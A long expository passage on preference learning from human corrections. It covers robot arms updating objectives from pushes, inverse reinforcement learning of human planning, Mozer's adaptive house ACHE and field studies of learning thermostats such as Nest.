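Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat it as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal. Suppose the arm is carrying a mug too high above a table and someone pushes it down. The robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push, and takes the result as the path the person wants. It then compares the features of the two paths, such as their height above the table:

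new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

α sets the step size. The formula has the same form as the gradient step in maximum entropy IRL, with the corrected path in place of a demonstration. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the process while the person keeps pushing.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports a test of this method with ten people at the University of California, Berkeley. In 15-second runs, they had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or steer it away from a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it ignored them, and the cup followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for how well it understood them, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they didn't find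 it any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The learning robot was compared with a robot that ignored every push, which is easy to outperform. The learning robot also had an easy problem, because each task involved only one feature besides the length of the path. If that feature was the cup's angle, for example, the robot could only interpret the person's actions as being about the angle, which was always the right feature.

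When the robot is learning about two features, a push can teach it something the person didn't intend, since someone who pushes a cup down will often also tilt it. In a second study with 12 people, one version of the robot updated all its weights after each push, and another updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. When both the height and the angle were wrong, the second version ended up with more accurate weights and made fewer updates in the wrong direction. When only the height was wrong, it kept the weight for the angle more accurate but learned the weight for the height less well. Neither version saved the participants any time or effort overall.

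Both versions treat each push as a separate event, although a person may make several pushes as parts of one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) allows for people who accept a worse result now in return for a better one later. In its experiments, participants conveyed their goals better to a robot that interpreted the pushes as a sequence than to robots that learned from each push separately or only from the final path.

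### Pushes about something the robot doesn't represent

All these robots had a feature for whatever the person wanted to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to their body. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it can't learn this. But the push also moves the arm a little nearer the table, which the robot does have a feature for, so it infers that the person wants the cup lower. Keeping a probability for every weight doesn't help, because the probabilities only compare the available explanations, and here all of them are wrong.

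Bobu and colleagues' solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot noticed. They estimate the person's rationality β from the force of the push, u, and the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the feature, u*:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push. For a simplified arm with two directions, sideways and down, k is 2. If someone pushes with a force of 5 sideways and 1 down, |u|² is 26. A force of 1 straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so β is 2/(2 × (26 − 1)) = 0.04. If the push is 5 down and 1 sideways, β is 2/(2 × (26 − 25)) = 1. The robot learns a lot from the second push and very little from the first.

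To test the estimate of β, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each push a robot arm to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β as if the robot's model had included some of these features and not others. On average, β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to change (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a feature missing from the model still changed other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

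The robot can still misclassify individual pushes, even though the averages differ. The β values for relevant pushes varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. A clumsy push about height can therefore look like a push about something else, and the robot will give less weight to pushes from people who are bad at pushing.

Even when the method works, the person doesn't get what they want. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a coffee mug upright when the robot can only learn preferences about height. A standard robot learns false weights for height and starts to move up and down. With the β estimate, the robot mostly avoids this, but it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. The robot could at least use a low β as a signal to ask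 for help.

### Demonstrating to teach

People may behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who can reach a goal over grass or pavement while a robot watches to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either route, but a person who wants to teach the robot will always take the grass to show that it is allowed.

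Suppose the robot starts at even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is simply acting, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero. The second inference is better if the person is teaching, but if they just happened to take the pavement, the robot has become certain that grass is forbidden without good evidence.

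Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, assuming the person is teaching is riskier than assuming they aren't. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because a teacher chooses actions that help it. When the person isn't teaching, this robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its model of the person is correct. So a robot that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that wrongly expects teaching. The proof assumes that people's attempts to teach do help the robot, which isn't guaranteed.

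They checked this against a 2016 experiment in which Ho and colleagues paid 60 people to cross grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, participants were also teaching, and earned extra points according to how well another person did after seeing their route. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them, which would make little sense for someone who only wanted to reach the goal.

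As the proof predicts, the robot inferred the reward function less accurately when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were behaving ordinarily. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse when it assumed teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that the instruction to teach didn't affect everyone in the same way. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group, whereas the ordinary model was the better fit for about 90% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this 70% share, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still the more accurate of the two,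 so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, yet the robot that used it inferred the reward function no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted here to thermostats. Suppose there are three records from people who like a cool room (low, low, middle) and six from people who like a warm one (middle, middle, and high four times). Model A predicts that people who like a warm room choose the middle setting a third of the time, which is exactly right, while model B predicts two thirds. Only the middle setting is ambiguous. A system that starts at even odds and uses model A stays at even odds when it sees that setting. With model B, it assigns a probability of two thirds to the person liking a warm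 room, which matches the records because two of the three middle choices came from such people. Model B therefore leads to a more accurate inference about what people want, even though it predicts their behaviour less accurately.

It does so because its mistake cancels another one. The system starts at even odds, although twice as many of the records come from warm-lovers. If it started at the right odds, model A would do better on both counts. Real systems probably contain several mistakes, so correcting one won't necessarily improve the inferred reward.

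### Pilots, pedestrians and drivers

The human experiment in Hong and colleagues' study gives a more encouraging result, though the test is less direct. The ten people who played Lunar Lander tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A system that assumed they were skilled players could easily mistake where they crashed for where they were trying to land.

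Hong and colleagues treated a program that imitated the players as the true human. They blended this program, in varying proportions, with the near-optimal pilot that the system had assumed. The more the blend resembled the players, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad. However, they improved the model by mixing in the same program whose behaviour the system had to interpret. A designer who has to guess at people's biases can't correct the model this way, and might improve it in one respect while making it worse in another.

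*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) improved the model by changing how far ahead it assumes people look. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people take all future rewards into account, but earlier experiments suggest that they plan only a few steps ahead, and fewer under time pressure. Kim and colleagues therefore trained several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, using a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network sets the weight of each policy in each situation.

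The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in traffic situations excluded from training. AIRL is the adversarial method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
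| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same mix for a whole episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, mix depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full model gained 9.8 percentage points over standard AIRL in one task and 8.9 in the other, but only 3.0 and 4.3 of those points came from letting the depth vary with the situation. For pedestrians, a single limited depth had already produced most of the improvement. Direct copying predicted best in both tasks, and on the motorway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well.

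A reward function is meant to describe what people want, so the better model's effect on the inferred rewards matters more than its predictions. It seems to have changed the rewards very little. The two methods' rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the correlation between separate training runs of the same method. Either standard AIRL had already found roughly the right reward, or both methods made the same mistake. The methods share most of their assumptions, so we can't tell which from their agreement.

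One result for pedestrians supports the first possibility. Both inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. This makes sense if pedestrians want to cross and wait only because of the cars. A method that treated the more frequent action as the preferred one would have given waiting the higher reward in those six.

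Kim and colleagues also looked for links between the inferred planning depth and participants' personalities. Anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less (correlation −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after allowing for task performance. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when they came close to another car. That measure differed considerably between training runs, so it is too unstable to support firm conclusions about an individual driver.

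### Assigned goals and cooperative participants

Bajcsy and colleagues assigned goals because participants might otherwise have had different ones that the researchers couldn't observe. But this removed much of what makes the problem hard outside the laboratory, since participants didn't have to decide how much they minded a cup passing over a laptop and didn't change their minds halfway through. Paying people by the point, as in the tile experiment, has a similar effect. It gives them a good reason to want points, but some may also want to finish quickly, which the assigned reward function leaves out.

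The participants also knew a lot about the system that was learning from them. In the study with two features, the researchers told them which features the robot could represent and how it would learn from a push. Someone at home wouldn't know that a robot arm can't represent distance from people, and might keep pushing it away without understanding why it keeps getting lower. The tile experiment shows that people change their behaviour when they know someone will learn from it, though not all in the same way. A model fitted to participants who are trying to be understood may therefore work less well on people who have forgotten that the system is there.

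The robot studies had ten or twelve participants each, nearly all with technical backgrounds. The robot's movements lasted 15 seconds, and a road crossing took at most 30 seconds. Trials this short can show whether a system can interpret a push, but not what happens when a guest arrives, a habit forms, or someone gives up correcting a machine that keeps getting it wrong.

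## How a building learns from switches and thermostats

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested this kind of learning in his own home, a former schoolhouse near Boulder. His system, ACHE (Adaptive Control of Home Environments), was designed to run the lights, heating, ventilation and hot water. Mozer explains in *The Neural Network House* that few people want to program a thermostat, let alone a whole house, so ACHE had to program itself by monitoring how the inhabitant used the ordinary controls. Whenever someone turned up a light or the thermostat, the system treated this as evidence that it had failed to meet a need.

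The house had more than 75 sensors, according to Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier in *The Neurothermostat*. The sensors recorded light, sound, motion and temperature in each room, and whether each door and window was open. ACHE could set each of 22 banks of lights to any of 16 levels. The seven banks in the main living room alone allowed about 268 million combinations, which was too many to try them all.

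### From motion to light

ACHE first has to work out which rooms are occupied. Motion detectors alone can miss someone reading on a sofa, who hardly moves. The system therefore treats a zone, usually one room, as occupied until it detects motion in an adjacent zone that was empty before. This suits a single inhabitant, but if two people were reading together and one went to the kitchen, the rule on its own would mark the room they were reading in as empty while the other person was still there.

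The lighting equipment also responded slowly, so a system that waited for someone to enter would leave them in the dark for a moment. To avoid this, a neural network called the anticipator estimated the probability that someone would enter each of eight zones in the next two seconds. It did this four times a second, using 107 numbers that covered recent motion and sound, the doors, the time of day, and which zones were occupied and for how long.

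The anticipator labels its own training examples. When someone enters a zone and the network hasn't predicted it, the system uses the eight snapshots from the preceding two seconds to train the network to predict an entry. When the network predicts an entry that doesn't happen, the system uses that snapshot as an example of a false alarm. The network retrains after every 200 new examples. This trains it to predict where the inhabitant will go, but not what they will want when they get there.

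The system has to connect a complaint to the decision that caused it. If ACHE chose a light level every 200 milliseconds, it would make 18,000 decisions an hour, and any of them might have caused the inhabitant to reach for the switch. ACHE therefore sets the lights only when something notable happens, such as someone entering a zone or the daylight changing, and treats the time until the next such event as a single step.

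After each step, ACHE updates its estimate of what the chosen setting costs:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α c

Here Q(x, u) is the expected cost of light setting u in state x, so lower is better. The cost just incurred is c, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. In its general form, Q-learning also adds the expected cost of later steps. ACHE can leave that out for lighting because the next decision can completely undo the effect of this one.

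This approach is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning, and Mozer chose it because he thought an explicit model of lighting preferences would be hard to learn. Each Q value combines the inhabitant's discomfort and the price of electricity, so if the price doubled, the estimates would be wrong and the house would have to relearn them. A system that had inferred how much the inhabitant minded the dark could instead recalculate using the new price.

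### One cent against the price of electricity

Mozer measured both discomfort and energy use in money so that ACHE could add them together. A set of slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, lists the cost of electricity as 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and the cost of each device that the inhabitant adjusts by hand as 1 cent. The slides also list a cost of 0.1 cent per lamp for each of the anticipator's errors, though Mozer's book chapter of the same name gives 1 cent.

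ACHE initially assumes that the inhabitant has no lighting preference. The first time someone enters a dark room, it leaves the light off, since this uses no energy. If the person turns the light on, ACHE counts this as a cost of 1 cent, which is more than a short period of light would have cost. On the next visit, ACHE turns the light on at the lowest level. If the person turns it up, ACHE tries a higher level next time. Mozer reports that it takes three or four visits to find the lowest level that the inhabitant accepts.

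Whether ACHE turns on the light depends on how long people stay. A 100-watt lamp costs 0.72 cents an hour to run. A complaint costs 1 cent, as much as running the lamp for about 83 minutes. If the inhabitant usually spends two hours in the room without triggering a new decision, turning on the lamp costs 1.44 cents and leaving it off costs 1 cent. ACHE will then settle on leaving the lamp off and incurring the complaint.

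This doesn't save any electricity, because the inhabitant turns the lamp on anyway. It appears to because ACHE weighs the complaint against the energy it would have used itself, and leaves out the energy the inhabitant uses after overruling it. To the inhabitant, the house would seem unable to learn something obvious, when in fact it would have learned that they want light and calculated that providing it isn't worth the money.

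A price of 5 cents per complaint would move the break-even point to almost seven hours, which would largely solve the problem. A 10-watt LED would move it to nearly 14 hours even at 1 cent. But the inhabitant's behaviour doesn't reveal which price is right, because pressing a switch shows that someone wants more light but not how much having to ask bothers them. Mozer tried other ways to set the price of discomfort, including adjusting it over several months based on how much the inhabitants were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

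### Counting silence as consent

ACHE also tries to save energy by occasionally choosing a dimmer setting than the one it rates best. If the inhabitant doesn't object, ACHE lowers its estimate of the dimmer setting's cost.

Suppose the inhabitant spends an hour in the room each evening with a 100-watt lamp on, which costs 0.72 cents. Dimming it to 80 watts would cost 0.576 cents, but ACHE's initial estimate for that setting is 1.576 cents because it includes 1 cent for an expected complaint. With α = 0.5, one evening without a complaint lowers the estimate to 1.076 cents, a second to 0.826 and a third to 0.701. The estimate is then below 0.72 cents, so the dimmer setting becomes the normal one.

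Over a longer period, the light level depends on how often the inhabitant objects. Dimming saves 0.144 cents an evening and a complaint costs 1 cent, so someone who wants the brighter light has to complain on at least one evening in seven to keep it. Someone who dislikes the dim light but rarely gets up to change it will lose the brighter setting. The system can't distinguish this person from someone who hasn't noticed the difference.

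People put up with discomfort for a while, at least with heating. Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, analysed smart thermostat records from 1,400 single-occupant homes. Occupants took a median of 15 minutes to respond to a setpoint change of 8°F (about 4.4°C), and 30 minutes to respond to a change of 2°F. A controller that found no override after ten minutes would often have concluded too early that the occupant was content.

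Sharma proposes that people act once their discomfort has built up over time, rather than as soon as the temperature crosses some limit. On data from 634 thermostats, a model of this kind fitted to each home was better by one statistical measure than two simpler models at predicting when people would change the setting, but about equal by another. Sharma also found that some overrides are routine. Someone who turns the heating down every night at bedtime isn't complaining about the temperature, but a system like ACHE would count it as a complaint.

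People can also press a switch by mistake. The slides quote a magazine story about a man in Idaho who kept accidentally pressing the "all off" button on his lighting system, until the installer changed it to require two presses. ACHE would have treated each accidental press as evidence that he wanted the lights off, and counted a penalty of 1 cent for every lamp that went out.

Even a deliberate press may reflect a purpose that the sensors can't detect. An inhabitant who sits down in the living room at nine may want to read or to watch a film. ACHE records nearly the same state in both cases, so it has to learn a compromise setting and will get complaints on both kinds of evening. Mozer and colleagues later listed the value of explicitly classifying activities among the project's lessons.

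### Twenty-four days of lighting

Mozer's chapter reports 24 days of results for the lights. The cost of energy fell fairly steadily, but the cost of discomfort varied a good deal, partly because a programming error made ACHE attribute some costs to the wrong decisions. Mozer corrected the error partway through and continued training without restarting. After that, both costs settled at a low level.

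The early results are therefore little evidence of how fast the method learns, and the later ones come from a system that had already trained on faulty data and might have done better without it. The slides show a longer run of about three months, which again covers only the hours from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m.

A low discomfort cost means that the inhabitant rarely touched the switches. ACHE may have learned his preferences, or he may have become used to dimmer rooms or tired of correcting the lighting. Mozer was also an unusual inhabitant because he had built the system and knew that each press of a switch would train it, like the participants in the tile experiment who knew that someone would learn from their route.

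### Heating for someone who may not come home

Heating requires planning, because a cold house takes time to warm up. In *The Neurothermostat*, Mozer and colleagues describe a controller that sets the furnace to on or off every ten minutes. It plans two hours ahead, picking the sequence of 12 settings with the lowest expected cost from 4,096 possibilities. It then carries out the first setting and plans again ten minutes later.

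Running the furnace costs about 71 cents an hour. The cost of discomfort comes from a formula:

cost per hour at home = ($28 × ρ / 24) × max(0, |22.5 − temperature| − 1)² / 25

The $28 is an hourly salary, and ρ is how many hours of work a person would lose in a day spent at home in a room 5°C too cold. Deviations of up to one degree cost nothing. With ρ = 1, an hour at 18 degrees costs 57 cents. If the system estimates a 50% chance that anyone will be home, it counts half that cost.

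The controller learned to predict when the house would be occupied, using a lookup table of usual times and a neural network that picked up other patterns. For simplicity, Mozer and colleagues fixed the preferred temperature at 22.5 degrees instead of having the controller learn it, and simulated both the house and the inhabitant's discomfort. The only real data were eight months of records of one resident's comings and goings. The table gives the average total cost per day.

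| Heating policy | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Always 22.5 degrees | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5 when occupied, 18 when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer based on average departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learning controller had the lowest cost in both cases. More surprisingly, the timer did worse than constant heating, because its discomfort cost exceeded what it saved on energy. Raising ρ from 1 to 3 triples the cost of discomfort and leaves the timer's energy use unchanged, so the $1.62 increase in its total cost must be twice the original discomfort cost. At ρ = 1, the timer's discomfort therefore cost 81 cents and its energy $7.31. Constant heating used $7.85 of energy and caused no discomfort.

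The timer therefore saved about 54 cents of energy a day, but the resident often came home to a cold house. Whether the timer was worse than constant heating overall depends on ρ. The timer would be better if a day in a room 5°C too cold made the resident lose less than about 40 minutes of work. The researchers assumed a value for ρ instead of inferring it from the resident's behaviour, so the ranking of the two policies depends on their assumption about what he wanted.

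### An inhabitant who adapts to the house

*The Neurothermostat* assumes that the temperature of the house doesn't affect whether anyone is in it. This saves a lot of computation, because the controller can predict occupancy once instead of separately for every heating plan. The assumption also seems harmless, since few people would decide when to be home based on the temperature.

Mozer reported that he had made his schedule more regular to suit the house, and the slides list "mutual adaptation" among the lessons of the project. If ACHE predicts that he will be home at six, it warms the house by then, which gives him a reason to be there. Each punctual return then counts as further evidence that he comes home at six, although he may have done so partly because of the prediction.

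This also makes the system look better at predicting people than it is. Tests with artificial schedules compared the predictor's error with the error from assuming that nothing would change. The predictor's error was 74% as large when the schedule was very irregular, but only 2% as large when it was completely regular. So when an inhabitant becomes more regular, the house predicts him more accurately without having learned anything new about what he wants.

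This arrangement needn't be bad. Mozer may have been happy to keep more regular hours and waste less gas. But the records can't show whether he was, because they cover only the schedule he kept while living with ACHE. Comparing them with his schedule before the system was running would at least show how much his schedule had changed.

### Learning from overrides in simulation

Most building controllers since then haven't learned comfort from their occupants. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, by Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), notes that nearly all comfort studies using reinforcement learning rely on models of the average person, simulated votes or measurements of the building. For example, the office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) estimates comfort using a standard formula for the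 percentage of people who would be dissatisfied under given conditions. The system detects whether occupants are sitting, standing or walking, but the simulator uses this to calculate how much heat they give off.

A few designs have gone back to using overrides. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) simulates a controller that turns an air conditioner on or off based on temperature, electricity prices, forecasts, occupancy and a list of recent overrides. Each entry in the list is 1 if the occupant turned the unit on, −1 if they turned it off, and 0 if they did nothing. The controller cost less to run than fixed rules, kept occupants at least as comfortable, and came close to the performance of an optimiser with perfect forecasts.

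When the room is occupied, a 0 is again ambiguous, because the occupant may be comfortable, may have put on a jumper or may be asleep. Liang and colleagues describe overrides as more likely when the temperature moves well outside the occupant's comfort range. If the simulated occupants behave this way, a lack of overrides is good evidence of comfort, and the controller does well partly because its assumption is true.

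*Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, a 2024 master's thesis from Delft, simulates people whose behaviour is random, infers their comfort from how they use the thermostat, and converts this into a reward. A controller could learn from these rewards alone, without the standard comfort formula, so thermostat overrides can carry enough information to train one. However, the thesis supplied both the simulated people and the rule for interpreting their behaviour.

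Occupants' preferences also limit how much energy such a system can save. In an occupied academic building in Ottawa, BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* reports savings of up to 12.7% in a zone whose occupants were content with cooler rooms in winter, while a zone whose occupants preferred more warmth stayed warmer.

### Whose goal does the building infer?

Some researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to buildings, though the behaviour they learn from is not always human. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control for Building Energy Management* (2023), the "expert" is an existing controller that follows fixed rules. The researchers infer an objective from its actions and use it to train a new controller. A reinforcement learning system that starts from nothing behaves erratically at first, a serious drawback in an occupied building. The new controller performed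 about as well as the rule-based one, or better, before it began learning from the building itself.

Learning from a building's existing rules is a practical way to start, but any mistaken assumptions about occupants in those rules will carry over. Suppose the rules heat an office to 20 degrees and the staff sit at their desks in coats. A system that treats the rules as expert behaviour will infer that 20 degrees is the goal, and nothing will lead it to take the coats into account.

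*A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization* (2017) infers occupants' preferences from their choices about shared lighting and heating, and allows for the possibility that each person's choice may depend on the others'. Suppose an office sets its temperature to the average of two people's requests. The first person wants 21 degrees and expects the second to request 18, so the first requests 24 to bring the average to 21. A system that considered each person separately would wrongly conclude that the first person likes 24 degrees.

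### Asking the occupant

A system can avoid many of these problems by asking people what they want. Suppose it assigns equal probability to 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees as someone's favourite temperature. If it sets the room to 21.5 and asks whether they would like it warmer or cooler, an accurate answer rules out two of the four. A second accurate answer, with the room at 20.5 or 22.5, identifies the favourite. This is *active learning*, in which a system picks the question whose answer should be most informative. Bayesian versions update their probabilities after each answer, as in the earlier thermostat example.

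The answers can also include things the designers hadn't thought of. *LILO* (2025) combines this kind of search with questions in ordinary language. In one test conversation about thermal comfort, the user first asks only for conditions within their comfort preferences. When the system asks for specifics, they mention draughts at the neck, warmth from the ceiling and the temperature difference between head and ankles. It would be very hard to infer any of this from the thermostat alone. But when the system asks how important these things are relative to each other, the user says vaguely that draughts and ceiling warmth matter "a bit more" and that it's a question of balance.

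Language models could make such conversations easier, but so far researchers have mostly used them to give advice. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, found seven papers mainly about comfort and occupants, few of which involved direct control of a building. Some use language models to simulate occupants. The review warns that nobody has calibrated these simulations against real people's thermal preferences, so a controller that satisfies the simulated occupants may not satisfy real ones.

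Asking people what they want takes up their time. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) describes a study that sent questions to participants' watches seven times a day for four weeks, or 196 times in all. Each time, participants reported whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither, along with their mood, location and recent activity. Few households would accept this permanently. The study found no support for the idea that borrowing answers from similar people improves predictions, which had been one hope for asking each person fewer questions.

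Wearable sensors might reduce the number of questions. Ihianle and colleagues trained a separate model for each person to predict their answers from heart rate, skin temperature and the weather. They then tested three controllers that learned how much to warm or cool each person. The simplest, which considers only the next step, achieved the highest predicted comfort. However, the data contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so the researchers simulated the effect of each adjustment, and they used the same models to train the controllers and to score them. If a model was wrong about someone, a controller could score well with adjustments that would make that person uncomfortable.

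A system can also watch for an action and then ask about it. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) describes surveys that take less than ten seconds, many of them triggered by a change to the thermostat. They ask what temperature change the person wanted, how strongly they wanted it, and what else they had done in the past hour. The answers could show whether someone adjusted the thermostat because the room was cold or because they had changed clothes. They could also identify actions that affect the heating unintentionally, such as closing the curtains for privacy on a winter night, which also keeps heat in. But a survey triggered by a thermostat change misses people who are cold and don't adjust it.

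## Field studies of learning thermostats in homes and offices

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures people chose, then revised it as they made further changes. Its Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature if a motion sensor in the wall unit detected nobody for about two hours. Unlike Mozer, who had lived with a system he built himself, Nest's customers had to guess what their thermostat was learning, because the company didn't publish the algorithm.

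For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people between February and September 2012, in 19 households that had a Nest. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The researchers could then compare what the thermostat had learned with what people said they had meant, which Kempton couldn't do with the New Jersey logs.

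Nine participants from eight households said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight from seven households said that the learning didn't work well. Many in the first group kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature, so the learning seems to have worked best for people whose routines or preferred temperatures varied least. Most participants were satisfied with the thermostat overall, but largely because they liked its design and could control it from a phone.

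These proportions may not hold for other households. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men, and participants tended to be affluent and keen on technology. The researchers found some participants through their public posts about the Nest. They interviewed a second person in only four households, so they heard little from people who lived with a Nest that someone else had chosen. The individual cases are more informative, because they show how a thermostat can misinterpret a setting that made sense to the person who chose it.

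### Settings that meant something else

One man was pleased with his Nest in February 2012 but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest then treated the lower temperature as a daily preference. Auto-Schedule had no record of who was at home, so it made the same error as in the earlier example of an owner who heats the room for a guest.

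The thermostat could also apply a change made on one day to other days. *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, a later analysis of the same interviews by Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, describes a man who set 75°F (24°C) at half past four on a Wednesday and then found the same setting on the other four weekdays. Some guesswork of this kind is hard to avoid, because a thermostat that treated every weekday separately would need a month to observe four Wednesdays.

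Another owner kept changing the temperature during the first week because it was fun, and ended up with a schedule he called "crazy". He had been trying out the thermostat, not choosing temperatures he liked. He erased the schedule and then made no more than three changes a day, so that the Nest would memorise less. After nine months, he reported that it had stopped learning when he deleted some temporary changes from the schedule. He thought this was probably his own fault, but the Nest gave no explanation, so he couldn't tell whether the deletions had caused the problem.

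Others had the opposite complaint. One participant, who had chosen 75°F for the evening, called the Nest "arrogant" because it went back to a different temperature the same night. Choosing a temperature is much better evidence of what someone wants at that moment than of what they will want tomorrow. A thermostat can therefore give the same change too much weight when it sets the schedule and too little that night.

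When several people share a learning thermostat, its schedule can mix their habits. One participant programmed his Nest by hand so that it wouldn't learn from his family, who he believed set the temperature needlessly high or low and often forgot to change it before going out. This may have saved energy, but the schedule then followed his view of what the others needed. Some of the changes he wanted to exclude may have been good evidence that somebody was cold.

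Most participants expected the Nest to save energy, but many adjusted it mainly for comfort. One found that his house stayed warm for longer than he would have kept it with manual control. People rarely get up to turn the heating down when they feel fine, so a thermostat that learns only from adjustments gets many examples of people seeking comfort and few of them trying to save energy. A reminder could still prompt people to save. One man saw from the Nest's energy history that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. He didn't mind being less comfortable, because he made the choice deliberately.

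### Present but not moving

Auto-Away could mistake someone sitting still for someone who was out. One software developer was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80°F (27°C). He turned it back down to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off, then walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case that hadn't worked. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He still left Auto-Away off because he expected it to make the same mistake.

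Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to switch on when they were out. In one home, this went on for several days in the hottest week of the summer. A longer waiting time would make the system less likely to treat people who sit still as absent, but the system would then cool an empty house for longer.

A thermostat that detects no motion for two hours may still be wrong to treat the home as empty. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) cites earlier work in which motion sensors detected occupants only 33% of the time they were present. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every five minutes, and each reading has a one-third chance of detecting someone who is at home. If the readings were independent, all 24 in a two-hour period would miss the person only about once in 17,000 times. But someone working outside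 the sensor's view at two o'clock is probably still there at three, so all the readings miss them for the same reason.

Owners could also misinterpret the thermostat's behaviour. One couple kept pressing the Nest to show that they were at home. When Auto-Away later stopped switching on, the husband suspected that they had taught it not to. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was badly placed for detecting people.

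### Flagging exceptions

To fix the scheduling errors, Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, which would let people mark a change that the thermostat shouldn't learn from, such as a lower setting during a daughter's visit. The thermostat would still learn from all other changes. This would be easy to program, but people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, and it isn't clear when the thermostat should ask them to review earlier changes.

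People would also have to flag nearly every exception. If the owner in the earlier example flagged eight of the ten evenings with a guest, the other two would still give odds of 7.4 to 1 (a probability of 88%) in favour of the false conclusion. The method also depends on the normative assumption that people are right about which of their actions were exceptions.

Yang and Newman accept that the Nest lacked information that would have been fairly easy to collect, such as who was at home and how active they were. But they argue that more data and better models can't close the gap between what a system senses and what people intend, because some behaviour is unpredictable and some situations are too rare to form a pattern. Their argument is convincing for more data of the same kind, since more evenings with the daughter would only have confirmed the wrong schedule. However, a sensor that recognised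 her could have distinguished between the two explanations. The interviews show that this product lacked important information about people's intentions, but they don't show how much a better-equipped product would miss.

They also suggest that thermostats should explain what they have learned a little at a time during ordinary use, because people showed little interest in understanding the system until something went wrong. Alan, Shann and colleagues had 30 British households spend a month with thermostats that automated the heating according to the occupants' preferences and changing energy prices. The participants understood the thermostat differently, expected different things from it, and used it in various ways to respond effectively to the prices.

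### A year later

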